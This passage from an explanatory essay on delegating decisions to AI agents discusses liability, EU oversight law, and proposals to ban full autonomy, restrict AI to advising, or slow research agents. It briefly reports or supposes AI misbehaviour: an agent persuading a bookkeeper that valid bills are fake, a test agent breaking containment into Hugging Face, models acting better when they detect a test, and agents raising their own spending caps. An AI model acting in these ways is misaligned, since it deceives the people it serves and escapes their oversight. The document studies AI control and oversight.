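If the agent's actions count as the user's, the user may be sued for them. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since the court noted that Amazon can still regulate their access through its terms of service. Before the invoice agent logs in to a bank's or supplier's website, the firm should check that the site's terms allow it.

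### Decisions that need a person

Some laws require human involvement in the decision itself, as well as someone to answer for it afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing. It allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

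The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for a company to avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" and claiming that the decision was not "solely" automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a loan applicant to a lender, which refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the credit score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

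The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to the lender, which usually wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The court didn't say how much a person has to contribute for a decision to no longer count as automated. European regulators' guidance from 2018 says the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

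An agent might reject an employee's $60 expense claim as fraudulent, and a manager might then dismiss the employee. If the manager nearly always follows the agent without looking at the receipts, a court could treat the agent's rejection as the decision to dismiss. To counter that, the firm would need to show that the manager examined the evidence, heard the employee and could have reached a different conclusion.

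Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively if the systems are used in areas the law considers high-risk, such as recruitment, access to education and judging whether people can repay loans. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

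These rules don't require someone to approve every action, and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and lawmakers agreed in 2026 delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

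Neither law covers most of what the invoice agent does. Article 22 protects individuals, not companies, and paying a routine bill has no significant effect on anyone's rights. A self-employed supplier might have a case if the agent rejected a bill they depended on, but this is uncertain. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include paying suppliers either. Most programming and shopping agents fall outside both laws for similar reasons, even though they can do expensive damage.

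The same agent can come under the rules if the owner gives it a new task. Ranking applicants for a bookkeeping job, for example, is a high-risk use. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose its developer didn't intend takes on the developer's obligations, which a small firm could hardly meet.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) points out that the AI Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer, but doesn't settle what happens if the deployer is itself an autonomous agent. The paper also compares the policies of six open-source software projects, and only two explicitly cover contributions from agents acting without a human contributor. In practice, someone usually pays for the agent's model and computer, so the harder problem may be finding that person.

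### Who answers for the $1,240

The supplier's position is the simplest. It delivered the goods, and paying a fraudster doesn't normally cancel a debt, so the firm still owes $1,240. The supplier doesn't have to prove that the agent was faulty or the bookkeeper careless. But if the fraudster's message came from the supplier's real mailbox, the firm could argue that the supplier had failed to take ordinary care with its security. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a buyer had paid a hacker who had broken into the seller's email account, and a US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether either side had failed to take ordinary care.

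The firm chose the agent, connected it to the bank and set the bookkeeper's workload, so it should answer for those choices. It can't reasonably tell the supplier that the software is responsible. It should pay the bill promptly, then work out whether anyone else should share the cost.

The developer should answer for what it built and what it told customers. It designed a prompt that left out the new account number, and it may have known from other customers that people miss such changes. Whether the firm can recover any money depends largely on its contract with the developer. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of $1,200, the firm bears at least $40 of this loss and would bear at least $18,800 of a $20,000 loss.

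The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury or damage to personal property, so a firm can't use it to recover a lost payment.

Contract terms also affect whether the developer fixes the prompt. Suppose the developer has 2,000 customers, and showing the old and new account numbers together would save each of them an average of $100 a year. The change would cost $50,000 and prevent $200,000 of losses in its first year. If customers bear all the losses, the developer gains only a better reputation. If the developer bears a quarter of them, it recovers the cost within a year. A small firm can rarely negotiate such terms, but it can compare different vendors' terms before choosing one.

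The bookkeeper should answer for doing the job with reasonable care under the conditions the firm provided, which includes reporting honestly what happened and saying when the workload is too high. The bookkeeper shouldn't have to guarantee that every payment is correct. Different facts would change how much each party has to answer for.

| If the investigation finds that | More responsibility falls on |
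|---|---|
| The prompt hid the new account number | The developer, and the firm if it knew and kept using the prompt |
| The bookkeeper saw the new number, had time to phone the supplier and ignored a clear rule to do so | The bookkeeper, though the firm still owes the money |
| The owner had told the bookkeeper to stop delaying payments with phone calls | The owner |
| The supplier knew a hacker was in its mailbox and didn't warn customers | The supplier |
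| The agent changed the supplier's record although the developer had promised that it couldn't | The developer |

The owner should settle as much of this as possible before the agent makes its first payment. The written grant of authority can name who sets the payment rules, who checks changed accounts and who deals with suppliers' complaints. It should also give each person the time and access the job requires. The bookkeeper should read the grant before accepting the role, and be able to refuse responsibility for any check that the firm hasn't made possible. If nobody can properly check a type of payment, the owner shouldn't make the bookkeeper responsible for checking it.

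## Deciding whether some delegation should be refused altogether

A contract can settle who pays for a lost $1,240, but some losses are too large for anyone to repay. Several researchers therefore want to rule out certain kinds of delegation in advance, no matter how well the agent performs or who takes responsibility for it.

### The case for a fixed limit

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. It sorts systems into five levels by how much of the program the AI model controls. The last column gives examples for the invoice firm.

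| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program displays its text | Summarises a bill |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Sorts bills into "pay" and "query" |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Looks up a matching order |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Reads, checks and pays the month's bills |
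| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own payment program and runs it |

They would stop before the last level. The invoice agent that makes payments on its own is only a multi-step agent on this scale, because it chooses among tools the firm gave it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which bases its levels on the user's role, would put the same agent in one of its top two levels.

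Mitchell and her co-authors then examine how autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and fairness. They conclude that risk rises with autonomy for nine of these values, and that both benefits and risks can grow for the other five. For example, an agent might help a blind person use a busy staircase, but employers might also use agents to replace workers.

Security is one reason the paper singles out the top level. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes and runs new code, which could open a breach that the developers never considered. The paper also warns that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it, and says that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own. That restraint lasted only about a year,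 and Google's payment protocol now supports purchases with nobody present.

Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. Those people had a second source of information and the power to call off the response. Someone who could see only the faulty display would have added little protection.

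### Whether rising risk justifies a ban

Even if risk rises with autonomy, a ban may not make sense, because the benefits may rise faster. Justifying a ban also requires the claim that the last step up in autonomy adds more harm than good. Mitchell and colleagues make that claim, but they don't estimate how large the harm or the good would be, and they acknowledge that agents can become more helpful and efficient as they gain autonomy.

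The argument is weaker still if human review catches little. Suppose the invoice firm's bookkeeper, working without an agent, gets 1% of 12,000 yearly payments wrong, and the agent gets 0.5% wrong. If the bookkeeper approves the agent's payments and catches 13.6% of the errors, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the results are:

| Who decides | Wrong payments a year |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 120 |
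| Agent, with the bookkeeper approving | About 52 |
| Agent alone | 60 |

Removing the approvals adds about eight errors. If each costs $40, the firm loses about $330 but saves $36,000 in reviews. The firm also halved its errors when it first handed the decisions to the agent, so ceding control can reduce risk. These error rates are invented, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

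A fixed limit restricts how much an agent can lose, which an error count doesn't measure. The invoice agent can lose at most $10,000 a day because the bank enforces a cap. If the agent could write code that raised the cap, it could lose everything in the account. The owner has good reason to refuse it that power even if it makes fewer mistakes than the bookkeeper and nobody reads the approval prompts. This supports a ban on agents that can change their own limits, but not a requirement for a person to approve every step.

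Mitchell and Ghosh's later paper with Passi complicates the case for stopping one level below full autonomy. If supervising agents wears down people's attention and skill, semi-autonomous agents may be less safe than the 2025 argument assumes. A legislator who accepted both papers would have to either ban full autonomy and improve the conditions of oversight, or set the limit lower.

The paper also leaves unclear what the ban covers. Its list of levels puts any agent that writes and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary programming agents such as Claude Code. Elsewhere, it reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that can do this beyond constraints set in advance, which would allow a programming agent confined to a sandbox. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in sandboxes, so only the first definition would have banned that project, which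 had an obvious benefit.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) instead defines full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. An inspector can test whether software can run code, but would struggle to decide when an objective is the agent's own, because even an agent told to "clear the unpaid invoices" has to set itself smaller goals.

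Some people want fully autonomous AI because it might help explain human intelligence or make up for human irrationality. Others expect AI that matches people at most tasks to be autonomous by nature, and hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such an AI, people should still keep some control over it. Their reply is persuasive about hunger, since a system can suggest better crops without being able to override its operators. It doesn't settle cases where waiting for a person does harm, such as when a car has to brake.

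### AI that only advises

A more cautious limit would keep AI from acting at all. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something close to this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). The institute was a nonprofit that hoped to give a future superhuman AI goals compatible with human interests. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on such an AI, even if 100 leading experts had checked the design.

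Karnofsky thought a "tool" would be much safer than an "agent", and used Google Maps as his example of a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. In his description, both kinds of program first calculate from their data which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the execution. At the invoice firm, the drafting version stops at a list of payments, while the version that pays on its own sends the same list to the bank.

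Karnofsky expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools because most software already did. He knew that people might build agents anyway to gain power over rivals, but he thought anyone that reckless would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too, and would have to be stopped by security measures. He also accepted that people could gradually let a tool collect data without review, once they had seen that particular steps worked. The invoice owner follows the same reasoning when he or she raises the payment limit after three months of good payments. After enough such changes, the tool is an agent.

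Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that advice is not automatically safe. A program that chooses its advice by predicting the user's reaction could do harm through its advice alone. If it were told to reduce the number of unpaid bills, for instance, the quickest way might be to persuade the bookkeeper that valid bills were fake. People also can't check some advice. If a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, a scientist can't tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will work.

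Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally just advises people. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders too fast for anyone to approve. Whether software consults a person depends on whether the advice is worth the cost and delay.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology, developed this last point in a 2016 essay, arguing that competition creates pressure to turn tools into agents, partly because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person. Agents also have an advantage in learning because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use computing power, so they may give better answers as well as act faster. So even a developer who wants only good advice has a reason to build an agent.

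### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has revived the idea of AI that doesn't act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One forms theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. They invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for care when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They say the system could help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

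The system differs from Karnofsky's tool in how developers would train it. Training a model to imitate people may also teach it human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for answers people like may teach it to manipulate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method meant to avoid both risks. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain people's claims instead of repeating them. Training would never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

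Before the system gives an answer or lets an agent act, a guardrail estimates how much this would raise the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. It measures the difference in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a payment has a 2% chance of causing a serious loss, and holding it has a 0.1% chance:

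ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −3.9 + 6.9 = 3.0

Paying multiplies the odds of a serious loss by about twenty. If the owner had set the threshold at 2, the guardrail would block the payment.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm with the guardrail in place, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that. In a simplified example, if harm required ten independent underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening by accident, the chance of all ten happening together would be one in ten billion. But the errors may not be independent, since a single gap in the training data could cause all ten, and the proof does not cover unintentional errors caused by missing data.

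The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that labels claims and facts must achieve but don't provide it. The proof also doesn't cover people who misuse the predictor. The 2025 paper explains how someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, doing it and reporting what happened. The harness around a language model works in much the same way.

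LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its current research includes extending the system so that it can act. This is compatible with the original plan, which kept any actions in separate code that people can inspect. But it suggests that even people who prefer a pure adviser expect users to want more than advice.

### What the spread of agents has settled

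Karnofsky was right that an AI could have broad abilities without acting on its own. The first widely used chatbots wrote essays, code and legal advice but left it to people to use what they wrote. He was also right that programmers can separate calculation from execution, as the harness does in today's agents.

But giving models the ability to act turned out to be as easy as leaving it out. Developers put similar models in a loop with tools, and within a few years many people were giving them hours of work. This supports Gwern's prediction that users would choose agents for speed. It is weaker evidence for his claim that agents give better answers, because people might choose an agent that gives worse answers to avoid doing the work themselves.

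The spread of agents doesn't show that they are safe enough, or that advisers would be. Containment can fail, as it did when an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face. Bengio worries most that more capable agents will develop goals of their own, but the incident doesn't settle whether they will, because the agent was pursuing its assigned task. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI that can compete with the leading agents, so it is still unknown how much would be lost by giving up agents.

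### How sensible delegations could add up

Delegation could do harm overall even if every agent obeys its principal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably loyal, and an official can refuse a cruel order.

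In cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people told to cheat refused far more often than AI models did, which is a small example of this second kind of influence. A firm that replaces its staff with such models loses people who might have refused, even if nobody had planned to cheat.

The process could begin with decisions like the invoice owner's. One firm stops reviewing routine payments because the reviews cost more than they save. Its rivals do the same and cut their prices, so a firm that keeps closer oversight loses customers. Agents then also begin to choose suppliers and investments. As companies need fewer workers, people have less income to spend and less power to strike. The companies can use some of their profits to lobby for rules that let them delegate more, and all of this can happen without any agent disobeying or seeking power.

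People still have a large economic role that they could lose. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output and about 60% of output goes to labour. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They think absolute disempowerment could lead to human extinction.

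If governments taxed AI profits and gave people the money, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or their taxes. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to citizens. It offers some ideas for slowing the process but says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed objections. If AI agents own nothing, the income from their work goes to the companies' owners. That could concentrate power in very few people, but they would still be in charge, would have strong reasons to keep control, and might be few enough to coordinate. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power while AI does what people want is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

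People can legally own something without controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has little say in how the government spends them. But British kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, so their history is a poor example of losing power unnoticed. The objection may not matter much for the bookkeeper, because someone who owns no shares loses influence whether it passes to a few owners or to nobody.

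The same essay argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society can respond to a slow problem as it appears. The first point is hard to dismiss if the AI serves people's interests. The second depends on someone measuring the change and on people keeping enough power to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions in companies are made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised.

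Their scenario also depends on AI continuing to advance while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such gradual scenarios share. Mass layoffs or a series of costly failures might lead voters to interrupt that progress.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people and organisations to set the pace of change more than AI's capabilities do. They agree that AI will transform society, but a firm has to change its procedures before a better model makes much difference, and that takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They now call for serious reform of institutions and more work on resilience, society's ability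 to withstand harm when prevention fails.

Slow adoption gives people time, but not necessarily a reason to keep control. Kulveit's argument depends on which firms win, and a firm can still remove its last reviewer even if it takes ten years. Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" in an interview with Fortune (2026). The best evidence would come from comparing similar firms over several years. If those that keep careful oversight do as well as the rest, perhaps because they lose less to fraud, competition wouldn't push people out in the way Kulveit describes.

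### When agents do AI research

AI research is a special case because the agents help build their own successors. A mistake by an invoice agent loses one firm money, but a flaw that an agent introduces into a new model could affect everyone who uses the model, including firms that rely on it to review other agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

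These figures cover only tasks that people chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents do 46% of the company's research. People also still have to use the results. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently 46% of the time, an agent would finish the whole project unaided about 2% of the time, up from 0.06% at March's rate. Doubling the success rate on single tasks makes the five-task project 32 times as likely to succeed, so people could go from rarely delegating whole projects to doing so routinely within a few years, or sooner.

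Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly dangerous to use agents to build more capable AI, and would use the Scientist AI instead. Companies that already have research agents are unlikely to wait for it. Anthropic has chosen a smaller restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

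In two weeks, 36 copies of the model running in parallel could complete 3,000 four-hour tasks. If a particular failure never occurred, testers could be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar tasks. But the test would miss problems that appear only after months of work. It could also mislead testers if the model behaves better when it detects a test, an ability that Bengio and colleagues report in recent systems.

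Governments have begun to discuss a broader limit. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

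Almost every government could sign a statement that humans should keep control, including governments that disagree widely about what control means. One company might claim to comply because an employee approves each research project, even if that employee catches only 5% of the dangerous ones. Another might let agents work all night but prove in regular drills that staff can stop them and undo the work. The compact would need to define which of these counts as control.

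### Comparing a ban, a delay, a condition and a case-by-case rule

These limits would stop different things, and some are much easier to verify than others.

| Rule | Example | What it would stop | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may build agents that can override their limits | All use of such agents, if developers obey | Inspectors with access to each developer's systems |
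| Delay | A new model may not do capabilities research for 14 days | Harm during the wait, and later harm if testers find the problem and the company acts on it | The company, or outsiders who can see its usage logs |
| Condition | Agents may do research only while staff pass stop drills and catch planted errors | Delegation where those safeguards fail | An independent tester who can repeat the checks |
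| Case-by-case rule | The invoice agent may pay matched bills of up to $500 | Particular actions the owner considers too risky | The owner and the bank, from payment records |

A ban gives the most protection where a single failure would be unacceptable, because it applies before there is evidence of harm. It also gives up any benefits of the delegation, and a rival that ignores the ban may gain an advantage. Compliance is difficult to verify because a small change to a harness can give an agent new powers, and an inspector who sees a sandbox one day doesn't know whether it was there the day before. A ban on something specific, such as an agent having the password to its own monitoring system, would be easier to check than a ban on "full autonomy".

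A delay gives up less than an outright refusal and is easy to define precisely. The usage logs record the start date, although an outsider needs some assurance that they are complete. Waiting does not fix faults by itself, so the rule has to specify who can extend the delay if testers find a serious fault on day 13.

Permission to delegate can be made conditional on the agent passing a test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates that would work this way. The tester has to be able to refuse permission, and even then the condition protects only against failures that the tests can reveal. It therefore suits invoice payments, where a firm can plant errors and count how many the agent misses, better than research on models that may recognise a test.

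Case-by-case rules let owners use what they know about their own business, such as which suppliers are reliable. A national law on AI could hardly specify that a courier's bills may differ from their orders by $10. But each owner sees only one firm. If 100,000 owners each decide correctly that their own agent can pay small bills alone, none of them has considered what happens when most payments in the economy are made without human review. A statistics agency could add up those payments from surveys or bank data, using the measure of unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Governments could then decide how much unsupervised spending to allow before most firms lose the ability to do the work themselves.
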